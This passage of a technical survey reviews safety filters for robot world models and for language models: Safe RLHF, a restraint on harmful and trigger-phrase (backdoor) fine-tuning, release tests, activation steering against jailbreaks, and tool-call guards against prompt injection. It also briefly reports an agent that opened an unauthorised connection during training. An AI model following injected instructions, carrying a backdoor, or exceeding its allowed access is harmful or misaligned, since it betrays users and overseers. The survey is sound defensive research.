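Latent uncertainty can also be misleading when the environment stays the same. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (*Biased Dreams*, 2026) studied the recurrent world model behind Dreamer, a widely used learning system that UNISafe also builds on. They trained the model five times on each of four simulated control tasks and had it predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. They then carried out the same actions in the simulator to measure the true error of the predictions.

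The prediction error grew with each step, whether the starting state was familiar or unfamiliar. From familiar states, the ensemble's disagreement stayed low throughout. From unfamiliar states, it began high but soon fell to the same level, so the predictions seemed to become more reliable even as their error grew.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region of the latent space towards which predicted paths drift. The paths end up in well-covered regions, where the networks agree, whether or not the real robot would be there. In the comparison model, which used exact state readings, predictions from unfamiliar starts became unstable and the uncertainty stayed high. The evidence for the attractor comes from two-dimensional plots of selected paths, and Berger and colleagues call these results observations rather than definitive findings. The gap between error and disagreement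 is better supported, with 500 samples per time step in each setting.

The predicted rewards were also systematically too high, probably because a good policy visits the well-covered regions. Berger and colleagues did not measure safety estimates, but a filter trained on the same predicted paths could be too optimistic for the same reason. UNISafe has some protection because its safety value depends on the worst moment on a path, so one flagged step is enough to mark the whole path as unsafe. This helps against a sudden jump like the one in the purple rectangle, but does little against small errors that add up without any single step looking unusual.

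### A threshold that follows the errors

If advance estimates of uncertainty are unreliable, a filter can learn from its mistakes while it runs. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) built such a filter, ACoFi, in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. They object that UNISafe keeps a robot out of unseen regions even when they are safe.

ACoFi adjusts the threshold for switching to the fallback policy without changing the learned safety value. Before each action, a critic gives a safety score $Q$. After the next observation, the filter computes an updated score $R$ for the same action. It records how much $Q$ overestimated safety relative to $R$, or zero if $Q$ was not higher, and picks an allowance $q$ that covers most of the recorded values. Ignoring the discount, the filter allows a proposed action only if $Q-q$ is at least the safety threshold. With a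 safety threshold of 0.1 and a score of 0.5, the action passes if the allowance is 0.2 but not if it is 0.45.

"Most of them" is also adjustable. The filter aims for a miss rate $\alpha$, where a miss means that the critic's optimism exceeded the allowance, and updates a working rate after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{miss}_t).$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Huriot and colleagues used $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$ for the Dubins car, so a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 and a step without one raises it by 0.01. A lower rate means a larger allowance. If the rate starts at 0.2, five misses in a row bring it to zero. The allowance then becomes infinite, and the fallback policy has to take over.

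This method, adaptive conformal inference, does not need exchangeable data. With these settings, the share of misses over $T$ steps is within $17/T$ of 20%, so it is at most about 23% in a run of 600 steps. This bound holds because the rule can make the allowance infinite, which makes a miss impossible. But the guarantee covers only the average, so all the misses could come in the few seconds when the car is near an obstacle.

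Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated Dubins car with random disturbances to its speed and steering. The table gives the average number of steps per run in which the safety value was below the threshold. Each run lasted about 605 steps.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random steering errors | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
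| Random speed errors | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car always reached its goals. ACoFi used the fallback policy for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed threshold.

In a harder navigation task, a filter with a fixed threshold left 140 unsafe steps out of 1,000, while ACoFi left between 20 and 54, depending on the target miss rate. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the policy reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to about one.

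These counts have a serious weakness, because they classify a step as unsafe by the learned safety value rather than by what the car hit. If the value is wrong in the same way as the critic, neither the filter nor the evaluation will reveal the error. This happened in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. After the car entered the zone, ACoFi's measure of optimism stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed. The critic had learned from the faulty world model, and the updated score came from the same value function, so the two matched and the threshold did not change. In its developers' tests, ACoFi had handled random speed errors that left the average speed the same as in training, but here it failed when the speed increase was lasting.

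### Comparing predictions with observations

Cao and Bansal's own filter uses an error that neither the ensemble nor the critic can hide. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the encoder then infers the actual one from the new observation. The distance between the two is the prediction error. The filter uses it as follows:

1. It adds the latest error to a record of earlier ones.
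2. It draws a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius that covers most of the recorded errors. The radius follows the same adaptive rule as ACoFi's allowance, up to a fixed maximum.
3. It searches the ball for the latent state with the lowest safety value.
4. It switches to the fallback policy if this lowest value is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.15. While predictions are accurate, the ball around it is small and its worst state might have a value of 0.35, so the filter allows the action. After several bad predictions, the ball is larger and might contain a state with a value of 0.05, so the filter intervenes. At the start of a run, the filter has little data on prediction errors, so it uses the maximum radius. The radius is capped because a very large ball would contain latent states that correspond to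 no physical situation.

In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up. The filter intervened early and steered the car past the obstacle.

A larger test used a simulated Franka arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, including 1,286 failures. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with UNISafe, ACoFi, the latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues, and no filter. Under ordinary conditions, where the only errors came from an imperfect model, their filter had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate.

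Cao and Bansal then created larger mismatches by halving or doubling the time step of the world model, or by feeding it observations up to four steps old. Their filter kept the highest success rate, with far fewer failures than ACoFi or the earlier latent filter. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished because its uncertainty score kept crossing the threshold, which triggered the fallback policy and stalled the arm. Cao and Bansal suspect that contact with objects and a wider range of movements make the networks disagree more often than in the car task.

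UNISafe was too permissive in the slippery zone and too cautious at the shelf. Which error is worse depends on how the robot is being used. Cao and Bansal point out that a stalled arm has broken nothing and can try again, so excess caution may be acceptable in a finished product. It is a bigger problem during training, because the robot then doesn't learn about the unfamiliar states. Their filter also left more runs unfinished under the larger mismatches, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

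### 480 runs with a tomato

In the physical test, a Franka arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal recorded 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions, then replayed each throw with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. A good filter should rescue the failed throws and leave the successful ones alone.

| Condition | Failed throws rescued |
|---|---|
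| As in training | Many, with every filter |
| Sudden jerk of the dustpan | Many with Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe; few with ACoFi or the earlier latent filter |
| Observations ten steps old | Many with Cao and Bansal's filter; at most half as many with any other |

Both filters that worked in the second row had a signal that responded to the jerk. UNISafe registered it as an unfamiliar action. In the third row, UNISafe's networks agreed because every old image looked normal, but the prediction error stayed high for the whole run. At 15 decisions a second, ten steps last two-thirds of a second.

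The replays gave UNISafe one advantage it lacked in the simulated test. A recording continues whatever the filter does, so the arm could not stall as it had at the shelf. The physical results therefore provide little evidence of how each filter would affect a policy that responds to interventions.

The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per decision, roughly twice as long as the others but within the robot's 67-millisecond limit. Its main weakness is that it becomes cautious only after the model has made a bad prediction, and one bad prediction may be enough to lose the tomato. Cao and Bansal say that the filter gives no formal guarantee of safety.

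The filter compares only latent states, which leaves a blind spot that the experiments did not cover. In the hotplate experiment with an ordinary camera, the predicted and inferred states might agree perfectly while the wax overheated.

### What the guarantee covers, and how a filter can break it

Cao and Bansal do prove a result about the radius. With their settings for the simulated arm, it holds for at least 95% of runs that the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is no more than

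$$0.2+0.1+\frac{17}{T}.$$

The 0.2 is the target miss rate, and the 0.1 allows for the cap on the radius. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 47%. The physical arm used looser settings, which give a limit of about 56% for a ten-second throw, and that limit holds for 75% of runs. The theorem covers only prediction errors, so it doesn't limit how often the vase falls or the tomato misses.

Even this result requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, because the calibration runs determine the maximum radius. Using the filter can violate this assumption. Suppose an engineer calibrates it on runs in which a task policy controlled the arm throughout. Once the filter is on, it sometimes switches to the fallback policy, which pulls the arm into positions that the calibration runs never reached. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this limitation. The engineer could recalibrate on filtered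 runs, but if that changes the threshold, the filter will intervene at different moments and the runs will change again.

Training makes the mismatch larger. Each update changes the policy, and the selection effect pushes it towards actions that the filter wrongly accepts. A threshold calibrated before training therefore no longer matches the current policy. The adaptive rule avoids this problem because it works for any sequence of data, but its guarantee covers only the long-run average.

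### Identifying the new conditions

Instead of allowing for larger errors, a filter can try to work out what has changed. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, did this for simulated robots whose gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied from one episode to the next. The robot could not observe these quantities. Its model predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

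$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_i b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t),$$

where the functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained in advance and the weights $b_i$ come from a quick fit to recent movements. In a simple case, one function might describe motion on a dry floor and another motion on ice, and equal weights would then describe a floor between the two. The networks stay fixed while the robot runs, so only a handful of numbers have to change.

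The shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It then subtracts a margin from each action's predicted clearance. In the simplest case, the margin is twice the adaptive conformal error bound, so an action with a predicted clearance of 0.3 metres passes if the bound is 0.1 but fails if it is 0.2. If no action passes, the shield takes the one with the highest score.

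In training, the hidden quantities ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. The test used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and more obstacles. Across four tasks and two robots, the shield combined with a safety term in the policy's training balanced reward and violations better than six established methods, even though those methods received the true values of the hidden quantities. The shield skips its full check when the robot is far from any hazard, so the check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task.

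With a target failure rate of 2%, the theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by

$$0.02+0.98\,\bar\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ reflects how often the shield finds no safe action. If it always finds one, the limit is 20 unsafe steps in 1,000. If it fails on a tenth of steps, the limit is 118. The proof also assumes that the error bound holds on 98% of steps, which is the very thing that extreme conditions put in doubt. All the tests took place in simulation, and the paper itself warns of "false confidence" if the training data cover extreme dynamics poorly.

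Some hidden conditions are familiar but vary from one attempt to the next, such as the amount of oil on a spatula. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this case with a method called LUCID. A world model trained on such attempts predicts a range of outcomes, and an ordinary latent filter averages over them. LUCID instead trains an opponent to find the worst plausible outcome. Conformal prediction limits how far the opponent can depart from the world model's prediction, and a separate check rules out unfamiliar latent states, which could otherwise make every action look dangerous.

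In tests with a car whose steering randomly reversed, the failure rate was 3.8% with LUCID and 11.4% with a filter that averages. On a physical Franka arm, LUCID cut failures from 44% to 13%. The car's training data contained the same random reversals as the test, so LUCID's gain there came from better use of known variation. LUCID's calibration still needs new runs to be exchangeable with old ones, and the car test included no condition like a slippery zone that appears after training.

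### A budget instead of a boundary

A filter can also adapt to how much harm has already occurred. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, worked with policies that adjust to a new task by reading a record of earlier attempts, without any change to their weights. Their shield computes

$$b=B_t-\hat Q_C^+(z_t,a),$$

where $B_t$ is what remains of the episode's cost budget and $\hat Q_C^+$ is the highest of several critics' estimates of the cost still to come. Unlike SOOPER's gate, which replaces an action that would exceed the budget, the Q-Barrier shield only makes it less likely, by multiplying its weight by $e^{b}$ when $b$ is negative. With a remaining budget of 2 and a predicted cost of 4, the weight falls to about 0.14. If all the candidate actions exceed the budget by the same amount, the reductions cancel out and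 the shield has no effect.

In three of the five simulated test tasks, the goals and obstacles moved from the centre of the area to its edges. The other two, SafetyAnt and SafetyHalfCheetah, used new target speeds from within the training range, a much milder change. The table compares the same type of policy with and without the shield.

| Task | Reward, without and with shield | Cost, without and with shield |
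|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom (find a hidden goal) | 0.62 → 0.90 | 1.66 → 0.87 |
| SafetyAnt (four-legged runner) | 248 → 324 | 1.34 → 0.34 |
| SafetyHalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 253 → 154 | 1.84 → 0.35 |

In the remaining two tasks, the shielded policy had a higher cost than the unshielded one for the first episode or two and a lower cost after that. The two-legged runner lost 39% of its reward. It also had the largest latent prediction error of the five tasks, which may have made the critics too pessimistic. When the budget was close to zero, even small errors could push the cost over it.

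Under the accompanying theorem, the margin $b$ can shrink in one step by at most the critic's error plus a multiple of the world model's error. Neither error is known in advance in a new environment, and the shield may still pick an action with a negative margin. The paper therefore states that the bound does not certify safety over a whole run.

### New safety rules in words

The operator may also change the rule while the robot and its surroundings stay the same. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested a single filter that takes its rule as a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box. An encoder from a vision-language-action model combines the sentence with camera images and the robot's joint readings, and a safety critic uses the result to score actions.

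The filter was unreliable even on rules it was trained on. When the simulated arm had to move a block past forbidden objects, the filter cut the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. When the arm had to wipe a table, the collision rate fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%.

To test new rules, the researchers replaced the familiar objects with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box. Each scene contained one forbidden object and one the arm was allowed to touch, and the controller drove the arm towards each in turn. In a stacking task, they changed the colours of two blocks and checked whether the arm still picked up the blocks in the instructed order.

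| Test | Objects from training | New objects or colours |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: hit the forbidden object | 26% | 52% |
| Moving a block: touched the permitted object | 74% | 60% |
| Wiping: hit the forbidden object | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping: touched the permitted object | 56% | 70% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 80% | 82% |
| Stacking four blocks: correct order | 64% | 44% |

The difference between the first two rows measures how much the filter's decisions depend on the sentence. With new objects, it shrank from 48 percentage points to 8, so the filter treated the forbidden and the permitted object almost alike. In the wiping task, both rates rose because the filter intervened less. Only the rule about the order of three blocks worked as well as before. That rule names a colour, and the encoder had probably learned many colours before the filter's training began.

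A filter for a new kind of rule also needs someone or something to label failures. The researchers asked eleven vision-language models to judge 500 images, half of which showed a violation. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations and correctly judged 95.2% of the safe images. Two models labelled every image as safe. The researchers therefore trained their filter on exact distances from the simulator. Such distances can provide labels for a rule about touching an object, but not for one about spilling a drink or leaving a stack unstable.

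## Learned cost models and guards in language-model training

A robot's sensors can detect a collision, but no instrument measures whether a language model's answer is harmful. Developers therefore train a cost model on people's judgments, and any penalty or gate that uses the model's predictions is subject to its errors.

The definitions of state and action carry over to language models, though developers can choose how much text counts as one action.

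| Action | State | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The text so far | The same text with the token added |
| A whole response | The prompt | The episode ends |
| A tool call | The request, the available tools, and all earlier calls and results | The tool runs and returns a result |

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) formulates safe text generation as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), with harmful language as the cost. When the model's actions are only text, the next state is the existing text plus the new text, so no world model is needed and only the harm is unknown. Tool calls bring back the uncertainty found in robotics, because a command can have effects that its wording doesn't reveal.

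### Separate scores for help and harm

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses with a high predicted reward. But a single preference combines judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

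In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators first labelled each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, a modest improvement on the 62% agreement when they gave a single overall preference.

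The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$. The cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. For each pair of responses, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability.

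Suppose the cost model gives a harmful response a score of 2 and a harmless one −1. The loss terms are then 0.05 for the comparison, 0.13 for the harmful label and 0.31 for the harmless label. If the model added 5 to both scores, the comparison term would stay at 0.05, because it depends only on the difference. The harmless-label term would rise to 4.02, because the harmless response would now have a cost of 4. The labels therefore fix zero as the boundary between safe and harmful.

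Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this too hard to guarantee by reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0,$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. They set $d$ to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two, so that the average cost had to be −3 or less.

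The algorithm is the Lagrangian method that Zhang and colleagues later applied to household robots, with the same tendency to swing around the limit.

### What Safe RLHF achieved without a gate

The experiment began with Alpaca-7B, a small open model that follows instructions but readily gives harmful answers. In each of three rounds, the current model answered prompts, annotators judged the answers, and the team trained new reward and cost models, then the policy. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts meant to make the latest policy give harmful answers.

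Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. People and GPT-4 also rated the final model more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the first round's adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 rated none of the fixed weights' results as highly.

Safe RLHF does not block any responses during training. The policy writes each response in full before the cost model scores it, and a high score only makes similar responses less likely after the next update. If the policy made tool calls, any damage would occur before the cost model scored them. Dai and colleagues themselves recommended adding checks before and after the model responds.

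Retraining the cost model in each round partly protects against the selection effect, because the new labels cover what the latest policy writes. The first cost model classified 96% of its test responses correctly. The next two, which were also tested on responses to the researchers' adversarial prompts, classified about 85% correctly.

Several later methods keep reward and cost separate but change how cost is limited. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), RAD replaces the limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. The paper's own method does not change the model's weights and instead balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

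### Restraining risky updates

Training can also remove safety that a model already has. A few dozen harmful examples can be enough to make a safety-trained model comply with dangerous requests. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, built a gate that scales down such updates. For each batch of examples, training minimises

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \beta=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s.$$

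The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ is low when the model imitates the examples. The second term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original, safety-trained model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The risk signal $s$ ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose $\beta$ can range from 0.1 to 0.9. A batch of recipes with a risk of 0.05 gets a $\beta$ of 0.14, so the model mostly learns the recipes. A batch of bomb-making instructions with a risk of 0.95 gets a $\beta$ of 0.86, so the model mostly learns to answer as it did before. The trust region shrinks when the data look dangerous, unlike the fixed-size trust region in Constrained Policy Optimization.

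The risk signal can come from either of two safety models. One is a judge, the open language model gpt-oss-20b, which rates the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5. The other is a linear classifier that uses the model's internal activity after the request and before the first word of the response. The classifier ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 90% of the time, and it adds very little computation.

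Goel and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the range of attack success rates, or percentages of harmful requests fulfilled, across these models. The fixed constraint is an earlier method that mainly protects the first few tokens of a response.

| Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed constraint | Risk-based restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
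| 300 harmful examples | 0–9% | 96–97% | 4–14% | 2–9% |
| 100 examples of a fully obedient persona | 0–4% | 4–23% | 1–20% | 1–16% |
| Hidden trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | – | 10–95% | 9–46% | 4–18% |
| The same data, tested without the phrase | 2–19% | 3–8% | 2–11% | 2–13% |

Three other defences left success rates of 59% to 89% in the first test. But when all the examples are harmful, the risk signal should be high on every batch, so a strong constant restraint might work just as well as an adaptive one. Adapting the restraint matters when harmful examples are mixed with useful ones. Goel and colleagues also tested such mixtures, with as little as 1% harmful data, and report competitive performance on general instructions and school mathematics.

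In the obedient-persona test, the two Qwen models still had success rates of about 16%, compared with 21% to 23% after ordinary fine-tuning. The training examples show willingness to obey, which a safety model may rate as less dangerous than an openly harmful answer.

The last row shows a drawback of the method. Half of the trigger data paired harmful requests with refusals, which could teach the two Qwen models to be safer. Ordinary fine-tuning cut their success rates without the trigger from 17% and 19% to about 3%, but fine-tuning with the risk-based restraint cut them only to 12% and 13%. The restraint pulls a model back towards its original behaviour even when the data would improve it, and a predictor whose only input is the request can't distinguish a harmful request paired with a refusal from the same request paired with instructions.

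Goel and colleagues give two accounts of when the risk signal is computed. In one, the judge scores outputs of the original and current models for each batch. In the other, the system computes all the scores once before training. Scores computed in advance can flag dangerous data but can't show that the model has become more dangerous during training.

This gate also works on a fixed set of examples, so the model explores nothing. A developer could apply the same rule to batches of a policy's own attempts. That would limit what the policy learns from a harmful attempt but would not prevent the attempt.

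### A statistical test before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, put a gate at the end of training. Their method, HC-RLHF, has two stages:

1. The policy trains as in Safe RLHF, but under a pessimistic limit. The average cost plus a margin must stay below a chosen threshold. The margin grows with the spread of the costs and shrinks with the amount of data.
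2. The trained policy answers prompts held back from training. The cost model scores the answers, and a statistical test gives an upper bound on the true average cost:

$$U=\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average score, $s$ the standard deviation, $m$ the number of prompts and $t$ a multiplier that depends on the confidence level. The method returns the policy only if $U$ is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the developer can keep the old model.

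With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and 90% confidence, the margin added to the average cost is 0.10. At a threshold of zero, a policy with an average cost of −0.15 passes and one with −0.05 fails. The margin during training is much larger. The formula gives 3.4 for batches of 64 responses with the same standard deviation, so training would aim for an average cost of −3.4 or less.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. The HC-RLHF versions produced fewer responses with a cost above zero. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini rated the HC-RLHF version of one model less harmful 46 times and the Safe RLHF version 29 times, with 25 ties. HC-RLHF's stricter cost limit during training could explain this advantage, and Safe RLHF might do as well with a lower threshold.

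To check the guarantee, they ran the whole method 30 times with the smallest model, and it never returned a policy whose average cost exceeded the limit. But every candidate passed the release test, so these runs don't show whether the test would reject a policy that exceeds the limit. Thirty runs without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just below the 10% the theorem allows.

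### From the guarantee to actual harm

By the theorem, at most a fraction $\delta$ of HC-RLHF runs return a policy whose true average cost is above the limit. In the experiments, $\delta$ was 10%. The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, not the share of responses that are harmful, so a policy can pass while some of its responses score far above zero.

A cost score of zero need not mark the point at which people start to call a response harmful. Safe RLHF uses safety labels to set that point, but Chittepu and colleagues left those labels out and trained their cost model on comparisons alone. Their loss is the first term of the earlier formula. That term stayed at 0.05 when both scores rose by 5, so it doesn't determine which responses score zero. If training also keeps the scores small, as it did for Safe RLHF's later cost models, zero marks roughly the average response in the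 data. A policy could then pass by being less harmful than that average, even if people would call much of the data harmful.

The release test also uses new prompts but the same cost model that guided training. If the policy has learned to write responses whose harm this model underestimates, the test will underestimate it too. Human labels would avoid this problem. If annotators judged the answers to 4,000 held-back prompts and called 2.45% harmful, which is the rate for Safe RLHF's final model, the same formula would put the true share of answers they consider harmful below about 2.8% with 90% confidence.

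The guarantee applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the held-back ones. Suppose the limit on average cost is zero, and 99% of prompts lead to responses with a cost of −5 while 1% lead to responses with a cost of 20. The average is −4.75, well within the limit. If attackers find the weakness and raise the share of such prompts to 20%, the average rises to zero, and any further increase breaks the limit. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection and that such shifts can weaken the guarantee.

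It also assumes that each policy is tested only once, on a test set used for no other policy. A developer whose candidate fails will be tempted to adjust the training and try again. If five candidates are all slightly over the limit and each is tested on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes can reach 41%.

The remaining premise, that the average score is normally distributed, is the safest. With thousands of independent prompts, it holds approximately unless the harm is very rare and very large. For costs with a known range, Chittepu and colleagues also give a version without this premise, which raises the allowance from 0.10 to 0.68 when the range is 40 points.

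Neither the pessimistic limit nor the release test protects anyone during training. The limit is applied through a Lagrange multiplier, so earlier policies can exceed it, and the release test is run only on the final policy. The log-barrier method covers every policy used during training.

### Constraints on internal representations

Chen, As and Krause look for the boundary between safe and harmful inside the language model. Their method, SaP, learns a polytope, a region with flat sides, in the space of the model's internal activations. A state counts as safe if it lies on the right side of every facet:

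$$\phi_k^\top f\le\xi_k\quad\text{for all }k.$$

A small network computes the features $f$ from the activations of one layer, and the weights $\phi_k$ and threshold $\xi_k$ define the $k$-th facet. Training on texts labelled safe or unsafe pushes safe texts inside all the facets and each unsafe text outside at least one.

Before the model produces each token, SaP checks whether its activations lie inside the polytope. If they don't, SaP looks for the smallest change that brings them back in. This applies the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues to a language model's activations instead of a robot's actions. For example, one facet might require the sum of a weapons feature and an instructions feature to be at most 1. If the features have values of 0.9 and 0.6, their sum is 1.5, so the activations have to change until it is 1 or less. The approximate search takes only a few steps, so the activations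 may still end up slightly outside the polytope.

Chen, As and Krause trained SaP on the three most effective of a set of published attacks and tested it on nine, including new examples of the three used in training.

| Model | Attack success without SaP | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

Accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam hardly changed. But with SaP on, the attacks often made Ministral-8B produce incoherent text. An incoherent answer counts as a failed attack, so part of the improvement may come from these answers rather than from sensible refusals.

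A model that is better at detecting harm can be worse at correcting it. An ordinary neural network of the same size classified the training attacks more accurately than the polytope on all three models, for example 97% against 91% on Llama2-7B. But it was a worse defence when Chen, As and Krause used it to steer the activations. This is probably because steering searches for any state with a safe score, and a flexible network scores more states wrongly.

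In the other comparison, the polytope simply rejected every request it classified as unsafe. Ministral-8B's exam accuracy fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, so the polytope must have flagged many harmless questions. Steering makes these false positives hard to detect in a multiple-choice exam, because a small change in the activations often leaves the chosen letter the same.

SaP works on a trained model without changing its weights. Chen, As and Krause give no guarantee for it, and say that the known theory of learning polytopes depends on assumptions that are hard to verify in practice.

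### Checking each tool call

An agent can choose a harmful tool call because its user asks for one or because an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email (prompt injection). In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained TS-Guard, a guard model with about 7 billion parameters, for both cases. Before a proposed call runs, TS-Guard reads the request, the earlier steps and the call itself. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe, unsafe or controversial.

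TS-Guard was trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,200 labelled steps. Each judgment consisted of three answers, and each correct answer earned a third of a point. In the main tests, controversial calls counted as unsafe. On 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, TS-Guard missed 37 of 352 unsafe calls and flagged about 64 of 868 safe ones. GPT-4o missed none but flagged about 540 safe calls. Qwen3Guard, built to moderate text, caught only 6 unsafe calls.

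LlamaFirewall, an existing system, stops the agent when a guard raises a warning. Mou and colleagues' method, TS-Flow, instead passes the guard's analysis to the agent, which can then choose another action. The table gives results on AgentDojo for two agents.

| Protection | GPT-4o: attacks succeeded | GPT-4o: user tasks completed | Qwen2.5-14B: attacks succeeded | Qwen2.5-14B: user tasks completed |
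|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 26.9% | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| TS-Guard, agent stopped | 1.0% | 20.8% | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| TS-Guard, agent gets feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Giving the agent feedback prevented almost as many attacks as stopping it, and let it finish more of its assigned tasks. GPT-4o completed more tasks with feedback than with no guard, because without the guard the injected instructions diverted it from its tasks. Feedback worked better when it included an explanation. In a second environment, attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded 7% of the time when it saw the full analysis and 26% of the time when it saw only the safety rating.

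A guard may come to distrust a tool because the tool appears mostly in unsafe examples. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a data generator that builds a simulated task up to a risky step and continues it in different ways: the agent takes the unsafe action, refuses it, or finds a safe alternative. The generator also creates a harmless task with the same tools. The guard then has to judge the action in its context.

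The other weakness is uneven accuracy. After training on 3,000 examples, the 4-billion-parameter StepGuard judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The next phase, reinforcement learning that gives more weight to whichever group has the lower accuracy, changed these figures to 86.4% and 78.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 88.3% and 75.3%, so with reweighting the guard missed slightly more unsafe cases but wrongly flagged fewer safe ones.

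The trade-off was worthwhile when Zheng and colleagues used the guard to protect an agent. With the reweighting, task completion on AgentDojo was 90.7%, up from 85.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning, while attack success rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. Across AgentDojo and the harder AgentDyn environment, StepGuard reduced average attack success by 77.3%, from about 23% to 5%, and lowered task completion by 2.8 percentage points.

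StepGuard did less well on AgentHarm, a test in which the user makes the harmful request. It cut the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. StepGuard judged steps from AgentDojo more accurately than TS-Guard did (95.7% against 91.7%), but was less accurate on steps from AgentHarm (73.8% against 76.2%). Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the guard, and they state that StepGuard provides no formal safety guarantee.

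### Guards during training trials

Of these methods, only Safe RLHF and the first stage of HC-RLHF act while a policy explores, and both penalize a response after the policy has generated it. The risk-based restraint also acts during training, but on examples the policy did not write. HC-RLHF's release test, SaP, TS-Guard and StepGuard apply to a model that has finished training.

TS-Guard and StepGuard are the closest to the gates on robot actions, because they check a tool call before it runs. Such a check might prevent events like the ROME case, in which an agent opened an unauthorised connection during training. But in their developers' experiments, neither guard ran while an agent was training. Mou and colleagues trained the agent and the guard separately and leave joint training to future work. OpenAI's classifiers do run while models train with tools, but a call may already have run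 by the time anyone responds to an alert.

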